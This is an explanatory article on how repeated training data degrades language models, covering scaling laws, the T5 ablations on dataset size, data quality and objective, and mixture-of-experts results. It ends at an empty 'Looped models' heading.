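# What determines how much repeated training data hurts a language model: dataset size, parameter count, training objective and data quality

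## Repeated training data and how its damage is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, a long first stage in which the network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output) to predict that text better. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an English token averages about 0.8 words. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Image models often train for hundreds of epochs, whereas most large language models have trained for one or a few. Training on repeated text usually leaves a language model worse at predicting new text than training on the same amount of fresh text would, and past some point extra epochs make the model worse than it was before. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) called this multi-epoch degradation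 in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* and looked for the variables that determine its size.

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, where lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one quarter, the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes gives bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A token covers roughly four bytes, so 1 bit per byte is about 4 bits per token, which is the loss of a model that gives the right token a probability of one in sixteen every time.

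During the first epoch every token is new to the model, so its training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on text it has never processed. From the second epoch on, this no longer holds, because the model can lower its training loss by memorizing passages without lowering its loss on new text, which is called overfitting. Studies of repetition therefore report held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, switched to held-out loss for this reason. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, also deleted every training passage that matched a held-out passage in full.

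Repetition matters because the supply of text grows more slowly than the computing power available to process it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that public human-written text grows by 0 to 10% a year, while the datasets used for notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If these trends continue, the largest training sets will be as large as the whole usable stock between 2026 and 2032. The forecast already allows for repetition by enlarging the stock several-fold to account for multiple epochs. Smaller languages ran short much earlier. Muennighoff and colleagues note that, after filtering, one large web corpus contains about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes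 pretraining in general as moving into the same position, where developers have plenty of compute but must train on a fixed corpus for many epochs.

### Counting tokens and computation

Let U be the number of unique tokens in the dataset, each counted once; "dataset size" always means U. Let R be the number of epochs, so that R − 1 is the number of repeats. The total number of tokens the model processes is then

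D = R × U.

A model trained for four passes over 1 billion tokens has U = 1 billion, R = 4 and D = 4 billion. N is the number of parameters.

A training run takes approximately 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula is accurate to within about 10% for ordinary dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. A repeated token takes as much computation as a new one, so training a 1-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 1 billion tokens or one epoch on 4 billion takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs either way.

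### The one-pass law

The standard formula for how loss depends on size and data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model of the language would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, and it shrinks as D grows. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the group built to test it.

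The constants in the original paper were inaccurate because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the paper had rounded its results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the best use of a compute budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the DeepMind group had used to train Chinchilla.

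For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion fresh tokens, the corrected constants give a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 natural-logarithm units per token, which is not comparable with bits per byte. Model size (0.357) and data (0.356) contribute almost equally to the avoidable loss.

Now suppose the developer has only 5 billion unique tokens and makes four passes. D is still 20 billion, so the formula still gives 2.530. If the three extra passes had taught the model nothing, the data term would be 0.591, its value for 5 billion tokens, and the total would be 2.765. The law cannot be used to choose between these two losses or to predict a loss above both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that such laws do not distinguish a budget of fresh tokens from the same budget of repeated ones. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged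 that all their scaling runs used less than one epoch, and they left longer training to future work. Later laws account for repetition, either by counting repeated tokens at a discount, as Muennighoff and colleagues do, or by adding a penalty for overfitting, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) do in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.

### Two baselines, two senses of "degradation"

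How much repetition hurts a model depends on what the model is compared with. Chai and Xiong describe two baselines, both models of the same size N as the one trained on repeated data. The data-matched baseline trains once on the same U tokens, so the comparison shows the effect of the additional epochs. The compute-matched baseline trains once on D fresh tokens, which takes the same computation as the repeated run, so the difference in loss measures the effect of using repeated text instead of new text.

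Their measurements for a model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on web pages from the Common Crawl archive, show that the two assessments can differ widely.

| Training run | Total tokens D | Held-out loss (bits per byte) | Change from one epoch on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens, 1 epoch | 1 billion | 1.0696 | – |
| Same tokens, 2 epochs | 2 billion | 1.0063 | −0.0633 |
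| Same tokens, 4 epochs | 4 billion | 0.9791 | −0.0905 |
| Same tokens, 8 epochs | 8 billion | 1.0014 | −0.0682 |
| Same tokens, 16 epochs | 16 billion | 1.0885 | +0.0189 |
| Same tokens, 32 epochs | 32 billion | 1.2603 | +0.1907 |
| 4 billion fresh tokens, 1 epoch | 4 billion | 0.9553 | – |

The four-epoch run does clearly better than the data-matched baseline, with a loss 0.0905 lower, but slightly worse than the compute-matched baseline in the last row, with a loss 0.0238 higher. The first comparison is the relevant one for a developer who has 1 billion tokens and no prospect of more, while the second is relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for 3 billion new tokens.

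The same gap can also be expressed in tokens. Four epochs recovered 79% of the improvement in loss that 3 billion additional fresh tokens would have brought, but Chai and Xiong estimate that the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth only about 59% as many fresh ones. The two percentages differ because loss falls more and more slowly as data accumulate, so the last fresh tokens bring little improvement. Whether repeated data are "almost as good as" fresh data therefore depends on which of these scales is used.

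"Degradation" thus has two senses. It can mean that a model trained on repeated data has a higher loss than one trained on fresh data with equal compute. Every repeated run has some such gap, though it can be too small to matter. Muennighoff and colleagues found that an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. Degradation can also mean that loss starts to rise, so that more training on the same text makes the model worse. In the table, this rise starts somewhere after four epochs. The model is worse at eight epochs than at four but still better than at one, and by sixteen it is worse than at one.

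Where the upturn appears depends on how researchers measure it. Each row of the table is a separate run with its own schedule for lowering the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights, towards the end of training. A snapshot of the sixteen-epoch run after its fourth epoch could not replace the four-epoch run, because its learning rate would still be high. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results clearly worsened when the schedule was more than 25% too long for the number of tokens. Loss can also rise and recover within one run. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues drew most of the training tokens from a small, heavily repeated subset and saw loss on new text fall, climb in the middle of training, and then fall again. A rising curve is therefore a warning sign, but the final loss of a properly scheduled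 run is better evidence.

### Conflicting advice in 2022

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) advised training for a single epoch, arguing that overfitting does not occur in the first pass. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic gave a stronger reason for caution. They kept 90% of the training tokens unique and drew the other 10% from a tiny subset. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed like one about half its size. Xue and colleagues write that Hoffmann and colleagues also warned against repetition, but Hoffmann's paper only limits its findings to one epoch. Chinchilla, the model trained for that paper, went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

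Taylor and colleagues (2022) reported success in *Galactica* with about four epochs on a scientific corpus. Validation (held-out) loss kept falling until the largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth epoch.

These results are compatible. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small fraction of the corpus many times and compared their models with others of the same size trained only on unique text, so they measured the gap to fresh data. The Galactica result concerns the upturn, for a whole corpus repeated a few times. As Muennighoff and colleagues point out, it came without a comparison run on fresh data, so it doesn't show how much the repetition hurt.

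### Candidate factors, and what to hold fixed

Xue and colleagues examined five factors: dataset size, data quality, parameter count, the computation spent on each token, and the training objective, which is the prediction task the model trains on, such as guessing the next token or filling in hidden ones. They ranked dataset size, parameter count and the training objective as strong influences on how much repeated data hurts a model, and data quality and computation per token as weak ones.

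Ranking factors in this way sounds like turning one knob at a time, but the quantities are tied together by D = R × U and FLOPs ≈ 6ND. Nobody can change one of them alone. Suppose a run has 1 billion parameters and makes four epochs over 10 billion unique tokens, and a researcher wants to know what happens with twice the parameters. There are at least four ways to double them:

| What the researcher holds fixed | U | R | D | U/N | D/N | FLOPs |
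|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run, N = 1 billion | 10 billion | 4 | 40 billion | 10 | 40 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| N = 2 billion, same U and R | 10 billion | 4 | 40 billion | 5 | 20 | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |
| N = 2 billion, same U/N and R | 20 billion | 4 | 80 billion | 10 | 40 | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| N = 2 billion, same U and D/N | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion | 5 | 40 | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| N = 2 billion, same U and FLOPs | 10 billion | 2 | 20 billion | 5 | 10 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

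In the second row, the larger model has half as many unique tokens per parameter (U/N), which makes them easier to memorize. In the third, the corpus has grown along with the model, so there is no obvious reason to expect more overfitting. In the fourth, the larger model trains on each token eight times instead of four, and in the last, only twice. "The effect of parameter count" therefore means something different in each row, and it may differ in sign as well as size. Chai and Xiong trace several apparent contradictions between published studies to this choice of comparison.

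Dataset size has the same ambiguity. Quadrupling U at a fixed D cuts the number of epochs to a quarter, so the comparison reflects the effect of repetition. Quadrupling U at a fixed R keeps the number of epochs the same but gives the model four times as much training, so part of any improvement comes from the smaller B/D^β term.

Differences in data quality are also hard to measure by loss, because the floor E depends on the text. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so a lower loss on one corpus than on another does not necessarily mean a better model. Researchers have to compare each corpus with its own baseline or test the models on a common task, as Xue and colleagues did when they compared Wikipedia with general web text.

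Computation per token is the hardest of the five to isolate. In an ordinary dense model it is about 6N, where N is the parameter count, so comparing small and large models cannot show which of the two causes the damage. Separating their effects requires an architecture that breaks this link, either by reusing the same parameters several times for each token or by using only a few of its many parameters for each token.

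## Changing one factor at a time: the 2023 T5 experiments

Xue and colleagues arrived at their ranking by ablation. They changed one factor at a time in a standard training recipe and measured how much better or worse the result became. The recipe comes from T5, a family of language models that Google built in 2019. A T5 model has an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and a decoder, which then produces the output one token at a time. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used this design to compare dozens of training choices in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They pretrained each model on raw text and then fine-tuned it, which means training it for a shorter time on solved examples of a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage.

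Both groups trained on C4, a corpus that Raffel and colleagues extracted from one month of Common Crawl. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, and all but one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. The last filter helps a study of repetition because duplicates would repeat text even within one epoch and inflate the count of unique tokens.

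Xue and colleagues trained models of three sizes, T5-Base with 247 million parameters, T5-XL with 2.8 billion, and T5-Large in between. The standard run processed 2³⁵ tokens, about 34 billion. In some runs all of these tokens were distinct, while in others the model cycled through a subset of 2²⁹ or 2²⁷ tokens until it had processed the same total. The group turned off dropout and other regularization for these runs because they would have reduced overfitting.

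| Unique tokens U | Epochs R needed for D = 2³⁵ | U/N, 247 million parameters | U/N, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³⁵ (34 billion) | 1 | 139 | 12 |
| 2²⁹ (537 million) | 64 | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| 2²⁷ (134 million) | 256 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The bottom row is an extreme setting. The largest model has about twenty parameters for every distinct token and trains on each token 256 times.

The paper's stated training settings give only half the total number of tokens it reports. It lists a batch (the group of text sequences a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) of 128 sequences, 512 tokens per sequence and 2¹⁸ steps, which multiply to 2⁷ × 2⁹ × 2¹⁸ = 2³⁴ tokens. With 2³⁴ tokens, the model would go through the smallest subset 128 times instead of 256. Raffel and colleagues used the same batch size and sequence length with 2¹⁹ steps, which does give the reported 2³⁵, so the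 stated step count may be a mistake. The comparisons between runs still hold, since a factor of two would apply to all of them, but a threshold quoted as "256 epochs" may really be 128.

### Dataset size

All three runs trained on 2³⁵ tokens in total, so the run on 2³⁵ unique tokens is the compute-matched baseline for the other two. Xue and colleagues found that models trained on the subsets overfitted, and that the smaller subset hurt performance more. But with the total fixed, the model also repeats the smaller subset four times as often, which alone might explain the difference.

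Xue and colleagues therefore also compared 2²⁷ with 2²⁹ unique tokens at an equal number of repeats. Repetition still hurt the model trained on the larger dataset less. But with equal repeats, the larger dataset requires four times as much training, either through four times as many steps or through batches four times as large, and both change how training goes. Larger batches, for instance, give smoother estimates of how to adjust the weights, which alone can alter how readily a model overfits. They ran a control for batch size, and dataset size was still one of the strong factors.

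The larger dataset does better in both comparisons. It has fewer repeats in the first and more training in the second, but its only advantage in both is more unique tokens. The comparisons are therefore more convincing together than separately.

T5-XL trained on 2²⁷ unique tokens did worse than T5-Large trained on 2²⁹, although T5-XL has more than three times as many parameters and takes correspondingly more compute to train. Ordinarily the larger model would do much better. Four times as much unique text helped more than the extra parameters, at least when both models trained on text repeated this heavily.

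Raffel and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment four years earlier. They cut C4 to 2²⁹, 2²⁷, 2²⁵ and 2²³ tokens. For each size, they trained a 220-million-parameter model on 2³⁵ tokens in total and then fine-tuned it. In the table below, GLUE and SuperGLUE are averages over sets of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests question answering about a passage. Higher scores are better.

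| Unique tokens | Passes over the data | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C4 | less than 1 | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 |
| 2²⁹ | 64 | 82.87 | 72.03 | 80.97 |
| 2²⁷ | 256 | 82.62 | 69.97 | 79.78 |
| 2²⁵ | 1,024 | 79.55 | 64.76 | 76.27 |
| 2²³ | 4,096 | 76.34 | 59.29 | 70.92 |
| No pretraining | – | 66.22 | 53.04 | 50.31 |

Ten baseline models trained from scratch had standard deviations of 0.24 points on GLUE, 0.42 on SuperGLUE and 0.34 on SQuAD, which shows how much scores vary by chance. At 64 passes, the differences from the baseline are mostly within that noise, and two of the three scores are slightly higher. At 256 passes, the scores drop by 0.66, 1.39 and 1.10 points. Each drop is about three standard deviations, so the drops are real, but they are small enough that the model keeps more than 90% of the gain from pretraining on each test. Serious damage appears only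 at 1,024 passes or more.

Training loss fell further as the subset shrank, which Raffel and colleagues took as a sign of memorization. They suspected that a bigger model would be more prone to it. Their own model was smaller than any in the 2023 study and was trained with 10% dropout, and both differences should make their result look milder. In the 2023 study, Xue and colleagues found that parameter count does matter and that dropout is the only common regularization method that clearly helps.

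More recent work found a dataset-size effect in the same direction. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained a 0.3-billion-parameter next-token prediction model on subsets of a web corpus and found that larger subsets could be repeated for more epochs before fresh text became clearly better.

### Data quality

The idea that clean data might resist repetition came largely from *Galactica*, a scientific language model that Meta AI trained for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs of its 106-billion-token corpus, with little harm. Papers made up 83% of the corpus, and filtered Common Crawl pages only 1%. Meta AI also tested the models during training on 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a general benchmark with mostly non-scientific questions, and saw no sign of overfitting there. Its researchers suspected two possible reasons: a "quality factor", meaning that a curated corpus has more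 value per token to extract, and a "modality factor", meaning something about scientific material itself, with its formulas, code and protein sequences. They left open which factor was at work and how either would reduce overfitting.

The Galactica measurements give some reason to doubt both explanations, data quality and modality. All five models trained on the same corpus, so quality and modality were constant, but only the 120-billion-parameter model overfitted. It had 0.9 unique tokens per parameter, against 3.5 for the next largest model and more than 800 for the smallest. At the start of the fifth epoch, its loss spiked on every category of source at once. If some kinds of material tolerated repetition better than others, we would expect their loss to spike later.

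A comparison with ordinary web text also gives no sign that curated papers can be repeated more often than web pages. The model that Chai and Xiong trained on Common Crawl pages had about one unique token per parameter, much like the largest Galactica model, and its held-out loss also began to rise at some point after four epochs. The two studies differ in too many ways to treat the match as precise. Galactica was trained with dropout and weight decay, both set to 0.1, so regularization could also explain what its developers credited to the data.

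Xue and colleagues tested whether higher-quality data reduces the harm from repetition. They replaced C4 with Wikipedia, which has strict editorial rules and is a standard source of clean text in many studies, and compared a heavily repeated run with its baseline on each corpus. If quality were a major factor, the Wikipedia model should have lost much less performance than the C4 model. The Wikipedia model also degraded, and the group concluded that quality was a minor factor.

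The test has a flaw, which is that English Wikipedia is too small for a one-pass baseline. Raffel and colleagues noted that 2³⁵ tokens is only about eight times the size of Wikipedia, their smallest corpus, which puts it at roughly 4 billion tokens. A baseline that processes 2³⁵ tokens of Wikipedia must therefore repeat it about eight times, even if it is labeled as one pass. The drop on Wikipedia would then compare eight epochs with 256, whereas the drop on C4 compares one epoch with 256. The error is probably small, given how little 64 passes hurt performance in the 2019 experiment. Any effect would make Wikipedia look more resistant to repetition than it is, so it does not weaken the conclusion that Wikipedia offers little protection.

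A more serious limit is the choice of C4 as the lower-quality corpus, because C4 is already heavily filtered. When Raffel and colleagues trained on an unfiltered version, every score fell, with SuperGLUE dropping from 71.36 to 68.04. Pretraining on Wikipedia alone, the "clean" corpus, gave a SuperGLUE score of 68.01, also below filtered C4, probably because an encyclopedia covers a narrower range of writing. On SQuAD, Wikipedia scored higher than C4 (81.29 against 80.88) because SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia.

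These scores show that "quality" is an imprecise label for the difference between C4 and Wikipedia, which differ in subject matter, style and breadth at least as much as in cleanliness. The experiment supports the narrow claim that replacing filtered web text with encyclopedia articles does not prevent degradation. It provides little evidence about raw web text, textbooks or code.

### Training objective

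T5 learns by filling gaps in a passage rather than predicting the next token, a method Raffel and colleagues call span corruption. The training program removes about 15% of the tokens, in runs averaging three tokens, and puts a numbered placeholder where each run was. The model must then write out the missing pieces in order. In their example, the program removes "for inviting" and "last" from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". A 500-token passage would have 75 missing tokens in about 25 gaps.

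The gaps are random and change each time the passage repeats. Raffel and colleagues suggested that repetition might do little harm because this randomness can keep the model from ever seeing exactly the same exercise twice. It therefore makes sense to test whether an objective offers this kind of protection, and how much.

Xue and colleagues compared span corruption with UL2, an objective that Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, had proposed the year before. UL2 mixes three kinds of gap-filling:

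- Regular denoising is the same as span corruption, with gaps averaging 3 or 8 tokens and 15% of the text missing.
- Sequential denoising removes the last part of a passage, about a quarter of it on average, and asks the model to continue from what is left. This is close to ordinary next-token prediction.
- Extreme denoising removes half of the text, or uses long gaps averaging 64 tokens, or does both.

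The mixture has seven settings, and each gets roughly an equal share of the training examples. Three settings hide 15% of the tokens, one hides 25% and three hide 50%, for an average of about 31%.

UL2 was a serious alternative to span corruption. In Tay and colleagues' encoder-decoder tests on about 32 billion tokens, it beat a T5 baseline on all nine measures. Most of that advantage came from tests that gave the model a single example. After fine-tuning, the two objectives were close, with SuperGLUE scores of 73.1 for UL2 and 72.0 for span corruption.

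Xue and colleagues reported that, with repeated data, the model trained with UL2 memorized its text faster and so degraded more. This is plausible because, as Tay and colleagues noted, UL2's extreme denoising makes the model predict more tokens from each sample. They counted this as an advantage because the model learns more from the same text, but it also means the model exhausts what it can learn from that text sooner. Over 256 epochs, a model trained with span corruption predicts any given token about 38 times (15% of 256), one trained with UL2 about 80 times, and an ordinary next-token model 256 times.

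The length of the gaps may also matter. A reader can often guess three missing words from the grammar and the surrounding sentence, but not 64 missing tokens. When the gaps are long, recalling a passage the model has seen many times is therefore by far the easiest way for it to lower its loss. But longer gaps could also slow memorization, because the task is harder and the model sees each passage in more different forms. It takes an experiment to tell which effect is larger.

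The pretraining curves are the main evidence for calling the objective a strong factor, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they are not directly comparable. Filling a three-token gap with 85% of the text in view is easier than reconstructing half a passage, so the losses under span corruption and UL2 are on different scales. The curves still show which objective's loss turns upward earlier, but the sizes of the rises are hard to compare.

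Fine-tuning makes the two models comparable because both are then evaluated on the same tasks. Xue and colleagues used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and SQuAD, and reported averages and standard deviations over five runs. They did this for the standard set-up with C4 and span corruption, for Wikipedia, and for UL2. Scores fell by similar amounts from the baseline to the heavily repeated run for UL2 and Wikipedia.

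This is a problem for the ranking, which treats data quality as a weak factor because of the Wikipedia result and the objective as a strong one partly because of the UL2 result. If both changes leave a model with similar losses on the same tests, those tests can't justify putting one at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. The case for calling the objective a strong factor then rests mostly on the pretraining curves.

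Each drop is the difference between two averages, so noise in four averages affects any comparison of two drops. If single runs vary with a standard deviation s, an average of five runs has a standard error of s/√5, and the difference between two drops has a standard error of √(4/5) × s, or about 0.9s. A difference smaller than about 1.8s could easily be chance. Raffel and colleagues found that s was below 1% of the score for most of their tasks, so on a test where models score around 80, the drops would have to differ by up to 1.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The noise is much larger on very small tests. One SuperGLUE task, CB, has only 56 validation examples, and its score varied with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between identical training runs.

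The comparison of UL2 with span corruption is weak evidence that the training objective matters, but it does not show that the objective is unimportant. Both are forms of gap-filling, and the test did not compare gap-filling with plain next-token prediction, a contrast that matters more for today's models.

### One extreme setting, a handful of small models

The most obvious limit of the 2023 experiments is that they examine the factors mainly at one very high level of repetition, 256 epochs. Developers who repeat their data usually do so only a few times, and a factor that hardly matters after 256 epochs could still matter after four. Data quality might be such a factor, if clean text stayed useful for a few extra passes before it too stopped helping. Muennighoff and colleagues, also in 2023, varied the number of epochs widely and trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on as many as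 900 billion tokens, so their results are much easier to apply to ordinary practice.

The largest UL2 model illustrates the gap between the two regimes. Tay and colleagues trained this 20-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of C4, without dropout. C4 is about 745 gigabytes, or roughly 200 billion tokens if it has the same number of bytes per token as Wikipedia, so the model must have gone through the corpus about five times. It matched or beat the best published results on many of some fifty tasks. There was no comparison run on fresh data, so some damage may have gone unnoticed. Still, the objective that Xue and colleagues found especially prone to memorization caused no visible harm at five epochs, with about ten unique tokens per parameter.

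Whether a factor's effect looks "strong" also depends on how much the experiments changed that factor. Xue and colleagues changed the number of unique tokens by factors of 4, 64 and 256. To test quality, they swapped one fairly clean corpus for another, and to test the objective, they swapped one form of gap-filling for a mixture that includes it. A 256-fold change in one factor will nearly always seem to have a stronger effect than a small change in another, and there is no obvious unit for comparing a change of corpus with a change of size. The finding that dataset size matters a great deal is safe, but the order of the other factors is less certain.

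Changing one factor at a time also misses interactions between factors. Raffel and colleagues, who used the same approach, warned that it might miss, for example, an objective that worked best only on a model larger than their baseline. They used it anyway because testing every combination would have taken too much compute. Interactions are plausible with repeated data. The effect of an objective that speeds up memorization should depend on how many parameters the model has, and the benefit of a cleaner corpus could depend on the corpus's size. Experiments that change one factor from a single baseline can't test either possibility.

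The models were also small, and few developers now use their encoder-decoder design for general-purpose systems. Tay and colleagues point out that an encoder-decoder model has about twice the parameters of a decoder-only model that needs the same computation, because each token passes mainly through one half. The 2.8-billion-parameter T5-XL therefore needs about as much computation per token as a decoder-only model half its size. This makes a figure such as 0.05 unique tokens per parameter harder to apply to decoder-only models.

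Later papers often leave out these conditions. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) lists dataset size, parameter count and training objective as the key factors behind multi-epoch degradation, but mentions neither the repeat count nor the type of model. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) cites Xue and colleagues as evidence that autoregressive models degrade when they train for too many epochs. Other studies support that claim, but the ablations behind the ranking used models trained to fill in gaps in text.

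## Separating parameter count from computation

Parameter count and computation per token rise together in an ordinary dense model, so when a larger model is hurt more by repeated data, either could be responsible. The larger model may have more room to store passages, or it may process each passage more thoroughly and so memorize it sooner. If storage causes the damage, a developer with little text and plenty of compute can still use more computation on each token by reusing the same weights.

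### Layer sharing and mixtures of experts in T5

Xue and colleagues separated parameter count from computation in their T5 experiments by sharing layers. T5-Base has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. The layer-sharing version has six distinct layers in each half and runs each one twice, so the FLOPs stay the same but the model stores only about half as many parameters.

Xue and colleagues added parameters by using a mixture of experts. In a normal layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network, which holds a large share of the layer's weights. A mixture-of-experts layer has several of these networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Xue and colleagues put 16 experts in every fourth layer and sent each token to two of them.

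Another set of runs kept the parameter count roughly fixed and increased computation by running all 12 layers twice or six wider layers four times. The comparison was between models trained on repeated data and versions trained on enough fresh text to need only one epoch.

| Model | Stored parameters | FLOPs per token | Damage from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 distinct layers per half, each used twice | about 0.5× | 1× | milder than standard |
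| Standard T5-Base | 1× | 1× | reference |
| 16 experts in every fourth layer | about 2× | about 1× | much more severe |
| 12 distinct layers per half, each used twice | 1× | 2× | no clear increase |
| 6 wider layers per half, each used four times | about 1× | 4× | no clear increase |

The models with more computation even performed slightly better, which is why parameter count is ranked as a strong factor and FLOPs as a weak one.

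The "2×" for the mixture of experts may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, the Base-size mixture has 701 million parameters, 2.8 times the dense Base model's 247 million. If this is the same model, the parameter count increased by more than 2×, and some of the severity comes from that larger increase.

A mixture of experts also differs from a dense model in both its parameter count and how it divides the training data. Each expert trains only on the tokens that the router sends to it. With two of 16 experts chosen per token, the average expert gets one token in eight, so it trains repeatedly on much less text than a dense layer does. The mixture might overfit because of this division rather than its total size.

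### Dense models and mixtures of the same size

To separate the effect of parameter count from that of computation, Xue and colleagues compared each mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that had a similar number of parameters but did far more computation.

| Dense model | Mixture of experts | FLOPs of the mixture, relative to the dense model | Training speed of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
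| 784 million parameters | 701 million | 0.39× | 2.1× |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 2.4 billion | 0.32× | 3.8× |

In both pairs the two models overfitted in almost the same way. If computation per token drove the damage, the dense models should have degraded more, because they do about three times as much computation. Dropout rates of 0.2 or 0.3 also worked best against overfitting for both the 2.4-billion-parameter mixture and the 2.8-billion-parameter dense model.

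They also trained Base-size mixture-of-experts models with 4, 16 and 64 experts per layer. Adding experts changes little except the number of stored parameters, and degradation grew with the number of experts. The layer sizes in the paper imply totals of roughly 0.3, 0.7 and 2 billion parameters.

The 64-expert Base model overfitted more than the 16-expert one, but its behavior did not accurately predict that of the dense model with 2.8 billion parameters. Xue and colleagues suspect that very sparse models contain under-trained parameters, which is plausible because the average expert in the 64-expert model gets only one token in 32. The two models also differed more in parameter count than the earlier pairs, at roughly 2 billion against 2.8 billion.

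### Mixtures of experts that predict the next token

The T5 models learned by filling gaps in text, whereas most developers now train models to predict the next token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of next-token models. It distinguishes active parameters, the ones a token uses, from total parameters. The models had 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters and up to 8.5 billion in total. Models with the same number of active parameters all processed the same number of tokens, about 20 per active parameter, over anywhere from 1 to 1,024 epochs.

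The mixtures did better than dense models on fresh data and worse on heavily repeated data. With 80 million active parameters, the dense model's loss began to rise slightly at 8 epochs and the mixtures' at 4. The mixtures kept their lead up to 16 epochs and lost it at 32. Averages over five random seeds and eleven sets of held-out text show how large the reversal was:

| Model with about 80 million active parameters | Loss, 1 epoch | Loss, 32 epochs | Increase |
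|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 82 million in total | 4.81 | 5.48 | 0.67 |
| 64 experts, 244 million in total | 4.46 | 6.32 | 1.86 |

The standard deviations between seeds were 0.05 or less, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Jha and colleagues then increased the total parameter count, either by adding experts or by making each expert larger. Both changes made models more sensitive to repetition. Repetition hurt a dense model with 194 million parameters more than a mixture-of-experts model with 158 million total parameters and less than one with 244 million, although both mixtures had only 80 million active parameters. This order is expected if total parameter count determines the damage.

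In that comparison, the larger dense model trained on 4 billion tokens and the mixtures on 1.6 billion. At eight epochs, the dense model therefore had 2.6 unique tokens per parameter, against 1.3 and 0.8 for the mixtures. If unique tokens per parameter determined the degradation, the dense model should have degraded less than both mixtures. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues gave the 80-million-parameter models four times as much data and found nearly the same degradation at each number of epochs. Both results are hard to reconcile with the strong dataset-size effect in the T5 experiments.

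The models were also poorly trained by normal standards. For 80 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens, the corrected one-pass law gives a loss of about 3.6, well below the 4.81 in the table, though the two are only roughly comparable because the text and tokenizer differ. The models also scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests. The result agrees in direction with the T5 work and extends it to next-token prediction, but a threshold such as "32 epochs" may not carry over to well-trained models.

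To look for a mechanism, Jha and colleagues also tracked which expert the router ranked first for a fixed set of tokens. By a tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did, so each expert trains on nearly the same text in every epoch. When they removed experts one at a time from the finished models, they found that going from 1 to 32 epochs increased the harm from removing one expert 1.1-fold in models with 16 experts per layer and 2.3-fold in models with 128. This suggests that experts specialize more when data is repeated. Dropout reduced the overfitting without making the routing less fixed, so the group suspects that the overfitting comes more from what the experts learn than from the routing itself.

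Ordinary dense models also contain some parameters of this kind. The embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up only the vector for each incoming token. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. This rule works across model sizes only if the parameter count includes the embeddings. Embeddings made up 53% of their 23-million-parameter model and 15% of their 361-million-parameter model, so leaving them out distorts the comparison between small and large models.

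### Looped models

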